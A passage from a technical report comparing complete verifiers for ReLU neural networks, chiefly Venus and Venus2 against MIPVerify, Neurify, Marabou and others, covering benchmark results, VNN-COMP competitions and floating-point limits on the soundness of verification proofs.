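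Going from depth $d$ to $d+1$ requires the gain since the start to grow by more than a factor of $((d+1)/d)^{1/m}$. With $m = 4$, the gain must grow by more than 11% at depth 2, but only by more than 2.4% at depth 10. The penalty therefore gets weaker as the splitting gets deeper. This may be why Venus also stops splitting a sub-problem once its stable share exceeds a fixed cut-off, whatever the score.

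According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, first tries to solve a query within a short time limit and splits it only if that fails, giving each part a longer limit. Venus, by contrast, has to predict from the stable share alone which queries will be hard.

Venus runs two kinds of process in parallel. Splitters divide the input and put sub-problems in a queue once they have finished dividing them. Workers take sub-problems from the queue, encode them as MILPs, and run Gurobi with the callbacks that add cuts. The property holds if every MILP has no solution. As soon as a worker finds a solution, Venus returns it as a counterexample and drops the remaining sub-problems.

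### Five inputs against 784 pixels

The width of a first-layer neuron's interval is the sum of its inputs' ranges, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If all the inputs contribute equally, halving the range of one input narrows the interval by 10% when there are five inputs but by only 0.06% when there are 784, which will rarely make a ReLU stable. Halving every input's range would halve the interval, but this creates 32 boxes with five inputs and $2^{784}$ with 784.

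Choosing the split also takes longer. Each time it considers a split, Venus computes bounds for two boxes per input dimension, which makes 10 boxes for an ACAS Xu network and 1,568 for an MNIST image.

Results from ReluVal, Neurify's predecessor, show how quickly input splitting becomes ineffective on images, even when the allowed pixel changes are small. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, combined it with symbolic bounds and tested an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the layout Venus's developers later used. ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by one grey level out of 255, or about 0.004, but only 721 at two grey levels. In the Neurify experiments, ReluVal always timed out on MNIST at five grey levels or more, or about 0.02 and above.

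Bunel and colleagues saw the same contrast within one program. Their input-splitting method, which had done very well on ACAS Xu, did much worse than a plain MILP on a convolutional MNIST network, even on properties that the MILP could settle within 100 seconds. It had also done badly on the networks with two identical halves, which have at most 25 inputs, so having few inputs doesn't guarantee success. Splitting ReLU states scales better than splitting the input, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025).

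For ACAS Xu, Botoeva and colleagues set Venus's $m$ to 20 and its cut-off to 0.7, which allows a lot of splitting. For images, they set $m$ to 4 and the cut-off to 0.4, which discourages splitting and leaves most of the solving to Gurobi.

### Against three other verifiers

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with three complete verifiers on a desktop with a four-core Intel i7-7700K and 16 GB of memory. Venus used Gurobi 8.1. The time limit was one hour per query and 24 hours per benchmark.

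NSVerify, the group's earlier tool, represented plain MILP verification. Neurify splits on ReLU states, starting with those that have the largest influence on the output, and solves an LP after each split. Marabou, like Reluplex, repairs violated ReLUs one at a time and splits only when necessary. Its developers were still entering it in competitions in 2024, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

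There were three benchmarks:

- MNIST: 100 random images, ε = 0.05, two hidden layers of 512 neurons.
- CIFAR-10: 100 random images, ε = 0.01, hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 512 neurons.
- ACAS Xu: 172 queries, from the ten properties in the Reluplex paper.

Botoeva and colleagues write that they tested each of the ten ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks, which would make 450 queries. The actual number is smaller because, according to Wang and colleagues' list for ReluVal, six of the properties concern a single network each.

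The table gives the number of queries solved and the total time.

| Benchmark | Venus | NSVerify | Neurify | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (100) | 100 in 5,953 s | 95 in 26,907 s | 65 in 126,007 s | 0 in 86,400 s |
| CIFAR-10 (100) | 100 in 857 s | 100 in 6,899 s | 76 in 87,178 s | 0 in 86,400 s |
| ACAS Xu (172) | 170 in 19,643 s | 6 in 86,400 s | 167 in 23,629 s | 156 in 140,917 s |

Venus solved at least as many queries as any other tool on all three benchmarks, and decided every image for both classifiers. It was eight times faster than NSVerify on CIFAR-10, which is the clearest comparison in the table because both tools solved every query. The CIFAR-10 network is larger than the MNIST one, but Venus took an average of 9 seconds per query on it, compared with 60 on MNIST, probably because the radius is a fifth as large.

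Neurify's total of 126,007 seconds on MNIST consists almost entirely of penalties. It ran out of memory on 35 images, and Botoeva and colleagues counted each of these as a full hour, or 126,000 seconds in all. The 65 images it did solve took about 7 seconds together. The paper's statement that Venus was 21 times faster than Neurify therefore reflects how often Neurify failed. On the MNIST images that all three verifiers solved, Neurify was about 80 times faster than Venus, taking 7 seconds to Venus's 573 and NSVerify's 2,515.

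More memory might have helped Neurify, but memory was probably not its only problem with images. Wang and colleagues had tested it on a server with 256 GB, 16 times as much, and it still timed out after an hour on 137 of 500 queries for an MNIST network of the same layout, over a range of radii. Bunel and colleagues found that it solved none of their easy properties on a convolutional MNIST network within 100 seconds.

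The zeros for Marabou also say less than they seem to. With an hour per query and 24 hours per benchmark, a tool that fails every time gets through only 24 queries, so Marabou probably never started on most of the 100 images. In the same way, NSVerify's 6 out of 172 on ACAS Xu must be 6 out of about 30 attempted. Both are still very poor results. (Marabou's total on ACAS Xu comes to 39 hours, so either the 24-hour limit did not apply there or the total includes penalties.)

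Venus and Neurify performed similarly on ACAS Xu. Venus solved three more queries, but on the queries that Venus, Neurify and Marabou all solved, Neurify took 2,555 seconds and Venus took 5,528. Venus's total time was lower because it failed on two queries and Neurify failed on five, and each failure added an hour. Wang and colleagues had reported no timeouts for Neurify on ACAS Xu with the same one-hour limit, but they used eight cores. In the comparison with Venus, Botoeva and colleagues limited Neurify to two threads, while Venus ran two splitters and four workers.

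### What each part earned

Botoeva and colleagues also ran Venus on the MNIST benchmark with some of its parts switched off. All versions solved 97 images in common, so one can split each total time into the time for those 97 and the time for the other three.

| Version | Solved | Total | The 97 images | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain big-M | 98 | 13,555 s | 3,701 s | 9,855 s |
| Splitting only | 98 | 11,410 s | 4,130 s | 7,280 s |
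| Ideal cuts only | 100 | 6,778 s | 3,460 s | 3,318 s |
| Splitting and ideal cuts | 100 | 8,278 s | 3,565 s | 4,713 s |
| Dependencies between layers only | 99 | 8,561 s | 2,916 s | 5,645 s |
| Dependencies within layers only | 98 | 10,427 s | 3,204 s | 7,223 s |
| Both kinds of dependency | 98 | 9,729 s | 2,503 s | 7,226 s |
| Everything | 100 | 5,953 s | 2,573 s | 3,381 s |

Dependencies cut the time for the 97 ordinary images by about a third, while ideal cuts alone saved only 7%. Ideal cuts helped with the three hard images. Every version that solved all 100 used them, and with ideal cuts alone, those three took about as long as with every feature enabled.

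The two techniques hardly overlap, so it made sense to combine them. The combination had a better total than either technique alone. Contrary to what Botoeva and colleagues write, it did not beat both on every measure, because ideal cuts alone also solved all 100 images, and dependencies alone were slightly faster on the 97.

Splitting slowed verification of the 97 images both with and without ideal cuts, as one would expect with 784 inputs. The full version of Venus includes splitting anyway, and the table has no row for dependencies and ideal cuts without it. That combination might have been the fastest.

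Three images are too few to show much about hard queries. Venus solved 99 images with dependencies between layers and 98 after adding those within layers. A valid cut can't make a query unsolvable, but it can slow Gurobi's search enough to push an image past the one-hour limit.

Even without its cuts and splitting, Venus did better than NSVerify, which solved 95 images in twice the time. NSVerify doesn't use them either, so the difference probably comes mainly from the bounds. If so, better bounds account for about half of Venus's advantage over NSVerify on MNIST, where the total time was 26,907 seconds for NSVerify, 13,555 for the plain version of Venus and 5,953 for the full version.

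Botoeva and colleagues switched off dependency analysis, the paper's main idea, on ACAS Xu, so it did not contribute to the increase from 6 solved queries to 170. Most of that increase presumably comes from splitting.

### Why the middle radii are hardest

Botoeva and colleagues also ran Venus on 100 MNIST images at radii from 0.01 to 0.2. Venus averaged less than 90 seconds per image at every radius and was slowest between 0.05 and 0.07.

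At a small radius, the bounds are tight and most ReLUs are stable, so a proof needs little search. At a large radius, the bounds are loose, but most images have counterexamples and Gurobi only has to find one. At intermediate radii, the bounds are loose and many images are still robust or have few counterexamples, so Gurobi has to search a large tree to the end.

In the small network, the work grows as the bound to be proved approaches the true maximum of $g_2$, which is 2. Proving that $g_2$ stays below 2.7 takes one LP, because the first relaxation gives an upper bound of 8/3. Proving that it stays below 2.5 takes three LPs, and below 2.1 takes five. Bunel and colleagues measured the same effect on trained networks. Properties that held or failed by a wide margin were easy for nearly every method, and those with a small margin were hard. An image's margin shrinks to zero as the radius approaches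 the distance to its nearest counterexample, and for many MNIST images that distance is probably somewhere in the middle of the range.

Neurify also timed out most often at an intermediate radius on a convolutional MNIST network. Out of 100 images, it timed out on 12 at a radius of 5 grey levels, 90 at 10, 80 at 15 and 45 at 25. Ten grey levels are about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, so its timeouts peaked at a radius close to Venus's, although the networks differ.

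The main MNIST comparison, at 0.05, therefore used one of the harder radii for Venus. Botoeva and colleagues report only one radius for CIFAR-10, 0.01, so we can't tell whether it was an easy one.

### A hundred images and a setting for each benchmark

Solving all 100 of 100 random images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3%, or about 300 undecided images in a full test set of 10,000. MIPVerify had left one image of 10,000 undecided on a much larger network, though that network's training made it easy to verify. The Venus results also combine proofs and counterexamples into one count of solved queries, so they don't provide an adversarial error for either classifier.

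Botoeva and colleagues chose Venus's settings separately for ACAS Xu and for the image benchmarks, including whether to look for dependencies at all. For Marabou they used the settings from the 2019 Marabou paper on every benchmark, and for Neurify they report changing only the number of threads. They describe Venus as apparently the only tool that can handle both networks with few inputs and networks with many. The results support this only if the user knows which settings to pick, which isn't difficult because the choice depends mostly on the number of inputs.

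The Venus paper also reports that Neurify was faster at finding counterexamples. Whenever one of Neurify's LPs has a solution, Neurify runs the input from that solution through the real network to see whether it violates the property, which takes almost no time. Someone who expects a network to fail would do better to start with Neurify or a gradient-based attack, then use Venus on the cases where no counterexample was found.

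Botoeva and colleagues cite MIPVerify but don't compare Venus with it. They name Marabou and Neurify as the leading complete verifiers, and the only other MILP-based verifier in their comparison is NSVerify, whose published encoding uses a single constant $M$ for every neuron. MIPVerify would have been a harder test because it uses separate bounds for each neuron and tightens them with LP. The closest substitute in the paper is Venus's own plain big-M version, which has separate bounds but no LP tightening. It solved 98 of the 100 MNIST images.

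## Dependency-based branching and the tools in competition

The 2020 version of Venus lets Gurobi choose which ReLU to split next. In *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio moved that choice into the verifier. Their tool, Venus2, splits the query on the ReLU that forces the most other ReLUs into a known state, repeats this a few times, and gives Gurobi the smaller problems that result. Unlike the cuts in the 2020 version, each split removes the binary variables of the chosen ReLU and of every ReLU it forces.

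### Splitting on the ReLU that forces the most others

The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute bounds, then find dependencies with the tests from the 2020 version.
2. Build a graph with two points for each unstable ReLU, one for each state. Draw an arrow from one state to another if the first forces the second.
3. For each ReLU, follow the arrows from both of its states and count every state they lead to. The total is the ReLU's "dependency degree".
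4. Split on the ReLU with the highest degree. One half of the problem fixes it as active, the other as inactive, and each half also fixes every state that follows.
5. Repeat with each half until the splits reach a set depth.
6. Encode each remaining sub-problem as a MILP and give it to Gurobi. The property holds if it holds in all of them.

If the dependencies from one state of a ReLU require some ReLU to be both active and inactive, no input can produce that state, so Venus2 discards that branch without solving it.

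In the half where the chosen ReLU is inactive, Venus2 sets its output to 0 and requires its pre-activation to be at most 0. Without the second constraint, the solver could use inputs that activate the ReLU. The forced ReLUs don't need this constraint because the dependency already guarantees their state.

A depth of 4 gives up to 16 sub-problems and a depth of 7 up to 128. (The published pseudocode splits once more than that, which would double both numbers.)

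The small network, with $p$ limited to values from 0.1 to 1, has two dependencies: an inactive $h_1$ forces $h_2$ to be inactive, and an inactive $h_2$ forces $g_1$ to be active. Both also work in reverse, which gives these choices for the first split:

| Split on | Forced if it is active | Forced if it is inactive | Binary variables left in the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | nothing | $h_2$ inactive, $g_1$ active | 2 and 0 |
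| $h_2$ | $h_1$ active | $g_1$ active | 1 and 1 |
| $g_1$ | nothing | $h_2$ active, $h_1$ active | 2 and 0 |

Each ReLU forces two others, so their degrees are equal. But splitting on $h_2$ leaves four combinations of states, while splitting on either of the other two leaves five.

The difference can be much larger in a real network, because the degree doesn't reflect how evenly the forced ReLUs are divided between the two halves of the split. In a query with 100 unstable ReLUs, splitting on one that forces ten others when inactive and none when active leaves just over half of the $2^{100}$ combinations. A ReLU that forces five others in each state has the same degree, but splitting on it leaves 1/32 of the combinations.

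A split can also fix the states of ReLUs through dependencies that are not in the graph. When $h_2$ is active, $h_1$ is active too, and the pre-activation of $g_1$ becomes $(p+q) - (-p+q) = 2p$, which is at least 0.2. Recomputing the symbolic bounds after the split would show that $g_1$ is active, and the remaining problem would be an ordinary LP.

### When to split and when to leave it to Gurobi

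Building the graph takes time, so Venus2 uses one graph for several splits. It recomputes the bounds and builds a new graph only when no remaining ReLU forces any other. Later splits may therefore not use the ReLU with the highest current degree.

Many queries don't need splitting. Venus2 first gives Gurobi the whole query as a single MILP and starts splitting only after Gurobi has explored a set number of search nodes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio set this threshold between 500 and 10,000 nodes, depending on the network.

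They found that intermediate values worked best for both the threshold and the depth. If the threshold is too low, Venus2 builds graphs for queries that Gurobi would soon have finished, and if it is too high, Venus2 takes too long to make the first split on hard queries. A shallow depth leaves useful ReLUs unsplit, while a large one leads Venus2 to split on ReLUs that force the state of few others, even though each level can double the number of MILPs. For the main experiments they chose a depth of 4 or 7, again depending on the network.

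### All 336 queries

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested Venus2 on the fully connected ReLU networks from the first International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held in 2020. The benchmarks consisted of 186 ACAS Xu queries and three MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs. They tested each MNIST network on 25 correctly classified images, at both ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.05. Every tool had 30 minutes per query on a four-core desktop with 16 GB of memory and the same processor as in the 2020 Venus experiments.

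Three of the competing tools have not appeared earlier in this report. The nnenum tool, from Stony Brook University, tracks sets of possible values through the network and splits them at unstable ReLUs. VeriNet, from Imperial College like Venus, combines symbolic bounds with LPs and splits on ReLU states. ERAN, from ETH Zurich, combines approximation with partial MILP encodings. The table gives the number of queries each tool solved.

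| Network and ε | Queries | Venus2 | nnenum | Venus | MIPVerify | Neurify | Marabou | VeriNet | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 184 | 125 | 179 | 149 | not run | 76 |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.05 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 7 | 22 | 24 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 23 | 21 | 20 | 25 |
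| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.05 | 25 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 21 | 9 | 19 | 18 | 7 | 16 | 18 |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.05 | 25 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

(The paper prints 22 for ERAN on the four-layer network at 0.05. Its mean time there, 1,688 of a possible 1,800 seconds, and the printed total for ERAN both fit 3 solved and 22 unsolved.)

Venus2 decided every query. The differences between the tools depended on both network depth and radius. Most tools handled the two-layer network easily even at a radius of 0.05, but on the six-layer network at that radius, no tool other than Venus2 solved more than eight of the 25 queries.

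The results also compare Venus with MIPVerify, a comparison the 2020 Venus paper did not include. Venus was far better on ACAS Xu, where it can split the five inputs. On MNIST, MIPVerify did at least as well in five of the six settings, and it solved about twice as many queries on the six-layer network at a perturbation radius of 0.02. At least on these MNIST networks, the cuts and input splitting in the 2020 version of Venus gave no clear advantage over MIPVerify's bound tightening.

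### What "145% performance gains" measures

The paper's abstract reports "145% performance gains" over the state of the art. This percentage compares mean times over all queries. Venus2 averaged 96.6 seconds, and nnenum, the second-best tool, averaged 237.0 seconds, which is 145% more.

Nnenum left 43 queries unsolved, and if each counts as the full 30 minutes, they account for 97% of the total time behind its average. A longer limit could have made Venus2's gain look larger, and a shorter one would have made it look smaller. The paper also states that Venus2 solved 13% more problems than nnenum, but the 43 extra queries are 13% of all 336 and 15% more than the 293 that nnenum solved.

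Nnenum was faster than Venus2 on easier queries, averaging 1.8 seconds on ACAS Xu compared with 11.3 for Venus2. Nnenum and VeriNet also each solved more MNIST queries within 100 seconds than Venus2 did, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute to the time Venus2 spends building graphs and MILPs.

They then switched off parts of Venus2. These are the results on the two deeper networks at ε = 0.05, with the 2020 tool for comparison:

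| Version | 4 layers, solved | Mean time | 6 layers, solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Venus2 | 25 | 383 s | 25 | 606 s |
| New graph for every split | 24 | 472 s | 17 | 1,097 s |
| Random choice of ReLU | 23 | 712 s | 18 | 1,105 s |
| Single thread | 24 | 501 s | 21 | 1,154 s |
| Venus, 2020 version | 3 | 1,603 s | 3 | 1,595 s |

Choosing ReLUs by their dependencies helps, since choosing them at random solved seven fewer queries on the six-layer network. But the random version still solved 18 queries, compared with three for the 2020 version of Venus, so most of the improvement must come from something else. One candidate is splitting on ReLU states instead of inputs. Another is tighter bounds. In describing their 2021 competition entry, the developers mention choosing each ReLU's linear relaxation to reduce the error in later layers. Running MILPs in parallel is not the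 main reason, because Venus2 solved 21 of the six-layer queries on a single thread.

### The first competition, on everyone's own hardware

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) says that VNN-COMP began as a friendly competition with no winner. According to *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020), 18 teams had planned to take part before the pandemic, including those behind Sherlock, MIPVerify, Neurify and Venus. Eight took part, including the MIPVerify and Venus teams but not those behind Sherlock or Neurify.

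The benchmarks covered ACAS Xu, fully connected MNIST networks, and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had been trained for robustness at radii of 2/255 and 8/255. SAIL (2020), the Imperial College group behind Venus, supplied the three fully connected MNIST networks that Kouvaros and Lomuscio later used. The group reported that Venus and VeriNet were among the best tools on several benchmarks.

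These results can't be used to rank the tools because each team ran its own tool on its own machine, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory. Brix and colleagues describe the reported results as incomparable for that reason. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also cite the difference in machines to explain why their own ranking sometimes disagrees with the competition's. Their experiments in effect rerun the fully connected benchmarks on equal hardware, although one of the tools they compared was their own.

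### The second competition, with a shorter time limit

In 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team chose between a machine with 48 virtual processors and 384 GB of memory and one with a graphics processor (GPU) but only 8 virtual processors and 61 GB of memory. The tools therefore still ran on different hardware, but both machines cost about three dollars an hour.

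*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) ranks Venus2 seventh of 12 tools. Venus2 ran only on CPUs and entered three of the nine benchmarks. Its rank partly reflects the scoring, which adds up scores across benchmarks, so a tool that skips most of them can't finish near the top. MIPVerify did not enter the competition.

The MNIST benchmark shows Venus2's performance more clearly. It used the same three networks, with 15 images at each of ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, for a total of 90 queries. The time limit per query was two minutes for the two-layer network and five minutes for the other two.

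| Tool | Machine | Proved robust | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | with GPU | 49 | 21 | 20 |
| VeriNet | processors only | 39 | 21 | 30 |
| Marabou | processors only | 35 | 19 | 36 |
| Venus2 | processors only | 31 | 16 | 43 |
| nnenum | processors only | 35 | 12 | 43 |

Venus2 left almost half of the queries undecided, although it had solved every query on these networks in its developers' experiments. The time limit probably explains most of the difference. In those experiments, Venus2 averaged 383 seconds on the four-layer network and 606 on the six-layer one at ε = 0.05, but the competition stopped it after 300. It had also performed worse than nnenum and VeriNet on queries that take less than 100 seconds, and a short limit favours tools that do well on such queries. Still, VeriNet decided 13 more queries than Venus2 with the same limit and no GPU.

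Venus2 solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Six tools solved at least 183, so the benchmark was no longer much help in identifying the best verifier.

Venus2 entered none of the four CIFAR-10 benchmarks, which had convolutional and residual networks, some with more than 10,000 ReLUs. On the residual networks, at radii of 1/255 and 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved 58 of 72 queries and Marabou 39.

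MILP solving was more common in the competition than the list of entrants suggests. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, runs its bound propagation on a GPU and splits on ReLU states. For the MNIST benchmark and three others, it also used Gurobi with Tjeng and colleagues' encoding to find the tightest possible bounds for as many neurons as time allowed. MIPVerify's encoding therefore contributed to the winning MNIST result, although MIPVerify did not compete. Marabou assigned some of its processors to a MILP encoding of the whole query and the rest to a different search.

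### A comparison by the developers of Agrify

The competitions never ran MIPVerify and Venus on equal hardware. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran both, along with Neurify, on the same hardware in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, but they were promoting their own tool.

That tool, Agrify, starts with a PGD attack. If the attack finds a counterexample, its distance from the image is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one, so Agrify computes symbolic bounds only for perturbations up to that limit. In MIPVerify, the user chooses the limit. Agrify then builds a MILP much like MIPVerify's and uses Gurobi to find the nearest counterexample.

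Zhu and colleagues used the first 100 MNIST test images with a perturbation radius of 15/255, or about 0.059, on a 32-core workstation with 128 GB of memory. The time limit was one hour per image and 24 hours per network. The table gives total times.

| Hidden layers | Agrify | MIPVerify | Neurify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 24 | 203 s | 1,452 s | 799 s | 50 s |
| 40, 20 | 566 s | 2,262 s | out of time | 67 s |
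| 512, 512 | 24,731 s | 69,054 s | out of memory | 5,032 s |
| 500, semidefinite training | 1,028 s | 36,495 s | out of time | 36,377 s |

On the network with two layers of 512, Agrify, MIPVerify and Venus each left one image undecided. On the last network, Venus left four undecided, while Agrify and MIPVerify left none.

Zhu and colleagues write that Agrify performed best on all four networks, but in their results Venus was four to eight times faster on three of them, and Agrify was clearly ahead only on the last. They report a speed-up of "up to 69 times" in the abstract, but the largest ratio between two completed runs in these results is about 36.

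Venus was also 14 to 34 times faster than MIPVerify on the first three networks. Much of this gap probably arose because Agrify and MIPVerify looked for the nearest counterexample, while Venus and Neurify could stop at any counterexample within the radius. More than 80 of the 100 images had one on these networks, so Venus had the easier task on most images. Its advantage disappeared on the last network, where most images were robust and all the tools had to produce proofs. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's results on a two-layer MNIST network at a similar radius fit this explanation, since MIPVerify averaged 2.9 seconds and Venus 5.5.

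Agrify also checked an easier property than full robustness. By default, it searches only for images that the network would assign the label with the second-highest score, and ignores the other eight wrong labels.

Zhu and colleagues ran counterexamples from Venus through the network and found that some were not real, which they attribute to floating-point errors in Venus's code. Venus's counts of vulnerable images may therefore be slightly too high.

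### MILP solving in 2026

Neither MIPVerify nor any version of Venus has entered VNN-COMP since 2021. By 2022 the top three tools all ran on GPUs, which can process many branches of a search at once. Brix and colleagues credit GPUs with making it practical to solve tight encodings by branch and bound. Dedicated MILP verifiers leave branch and bound to Gurobi, running on CPUs.

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck came second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. All of the top eight tools ran on a machine with a GPU. Only three of the 13 entrants list a Gurobi licence, and for one of those it is optional.

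For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still encodes the query as a MILP, using tight bounds computed on the GPU. It also has a mode in which a MILP solver supplies cuts while the GPU continues the search. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* reports that calling the solver and collecting its results adds a few seconds, which matters only for easy queries. The same paper used Venus2 as the baseline for its own cuts, and ran those cuts in a MILP solver to keep the comparison fair.

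Researchers also still use the older tools when they need a complete answer for a small network. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) verifies robustness to geometric changes to an image rather than separate changes to each pixel. It bounds the possible pixel values between piecewise linear functions and passes the resulting problem to Venus. Its test networks include the two-layer and six-layer MNIST networks from the first competition.

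MILP-based verification can still take many hours, and BaVerLy, an extension of MIPVerify, reduces that time by verifying similar images in batches. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that it cut the average time for a set of images from 13 hours to 5. In the best case it was 4.1 times faster, taking 6 hours instead of 24.

BaVerLy groups images that activate similar sets of ReLUs and starts batching them inside the network, because the images themselves are too different to batch at the input. Even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in some pixel, several times a typical radius, so a region of pixel values covering both would also contain many images close to neither. Larger batches save more work if the proof succeeds but are more likely to fail, so BaVerLy tries different sizes and learns from the results as it goes, which made it 2.5 times faster.

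*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) exports the MILPs that Marabou generates and solves them with SYMPHONY, an open-source solver. It compares ordinary runs with warm-started ones, in which the solver reuses information from an earlier search.

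## How far an exact answer can be trusted

The definition of a complete verifier assumes exact arithmetic, which the MILP tools described here don't use. Gurobi and CPLEX calculate in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and a deployed network usually keeps fewer. Rounding can produce a false counterexample, which makes a robust image look vulnerable, or a false proof, which makes a vulnerable image look robust. False proofs are worse because no simple check exposes them.

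### What Gurobi accepts as zero

A solver that rounds numbers can't require every constraint to hold exactly. According to *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, Gurobi's default settings allow a binary variable to lie up to 0.00001 from a whole number and a solution to violate a constraint by up to 0.000001. Both limits are absolute, so they stay the same whether the quantities are near 1 or near a million.

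The false counterexamples that Bunel and colleagues found arise because an inactive neuron can output a positive value when $a$ is not exactly 0. With $u = 10{,}000$, a value of $a = 0.00001$ allows an output of 0.1. Active neurons have a similar error when $a$ is not exactly 1. With $l = -10{,}000$ and $a = 0.99999$, the constraint $y \le x - l(1-a)$ becomes $y \le x + 0.1$, so the neuron can output 0.1 more than its input. If 100 neurons each output 0.1 too much and each feeds a score with weight 0.1, the score rises by 1, which can easily change the label.

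The leak is proportional to the bound. It is 0.001 with $M = 100$, and 0.00002 with the true upper bound of 2 for $h_1$ in the small network. A stable ReLU has no binary variable, so it has no leak of this kind. In the network from MIPVerify's ablation, more than 97% of the ReLUs are stable at ε = 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues list better numerical behaviour, along with speed, as a benefit of their tight bounds.

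Users can also change the solver's settings. Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* allows a tolerance as small as $10^{-9}$ for binary variables, which would cut the leak at $u = 10{,}000$ to 0.00001, but according to Gurobi, very tight values may make the solver much slower. Gurobi recommends *IntegralityFocus* instead, which makes the solver look for solutions that still nearly satisfy the constraints after it rounds every binary variable to 0 or 1. This slows the search modestly and doesn't always succeed. Indicator constraints, which Fischetti and Jo used with CPLEX, may also give more accurate solutions, but they often take more processing time.

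Tolerances alone mostly cause false counterexamples, because loosening a constraint adds solutions and removes none. False proofs need another source of error, such as rounding when numbers are very large. If a variable can range from $-10^{10}$ to $10^{10}$, meeting a tolerance of 0.000001 requires 16 correct digits, more than double precision can reliably deliver. Gurobi warns that rounding may then lead the solver to reject the true optimum as infeasible.

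The same documentation demonstrates a failure of this kind on a linear program with 2,172 variables. A script multiplies the variables by random factors, which changes their units and should leave the answer alone. With factors of up to $10^7$, Gurobi still found the same optimum, though with warnings about its accuracy. With factors of up to $10^8$, it stopped almost at once and reported the model "infeasible or unbounded". MIPVerify's example notebook treats that same status as evidence that no counterexample exists. The notebook's network has ordinary weights, so its answer is probably right, but the status alone can't establish this. (Errors in a verifier's own code are a separate risk, as when Sherlock counted undecided Gurobi runs as proofs.)

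### The network on paper and the network in use

Even if a solver made no errors, its proof would be about a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so its result depends on the order of the operations. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$. Double precision has too few digits to store $10^{20} + 2020$ exactly, so a computer working from left to right gets 0. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, it gets 2020.

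A neuron with hundreds of inputs adds hundreds of products, and different software adds them in different orders. Even the same program on the same machine may give different results from one run to the next. *TAO* (2025) attributes such variation to the order in which parallel hardware combines sums, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling. Some systems force repeatable results, but they are considerably slower and harder to engineer. A proof about the deployed network would therefore have to cover every order the hardware might use, and Zombori and colleagues point out that parallel addition can make the number of these orders exponential.

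Precision matters just as much. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier whose own calculations are exact and formally verified, so any error had to come from rounding in the network. The certifier is not a MILP tool. It limits how fast the scores can change as the input moves, and certifies an image if the correct label's lead is large enough. Murray looked for pairs of inputs that the network classifies differently even though the certifier rules this out, and measured how far apart they were (in the $l_2$ norm):

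| Precision of the deployed network | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| Half (16 bits) | about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Single (32 bits) | about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Double (64 bits) | about $10^{-16}$ to $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |

The single-precision radii are far too small to matter in practice. At half precision, which many deployed systems use to save memory and time, the largest radius is about 2 grey levels out of 255, spread over the whole image.

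### False proofs on trained networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, obtained false proofs from MIPVerify without changing a network's weights. They trained the small convolutional network of Xiao and colleagues with adversarial training and RS loss, once for MNIST at ε = 0.1 and once for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. For each dataset, they randomly picked 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust.

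They then dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. For some image within the allowed radius, the correct label's score was now barely above the next highest, so tiny random changes to that image could let rounding error change the predicted label. They tried this on five ways the machine-learning library PyTorch can compute a convolution. The table gives the number of successes out of 32.

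| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

In total they refuted MIPVerify's proof in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of them. The same proof could hold for one implementation and fail for another.

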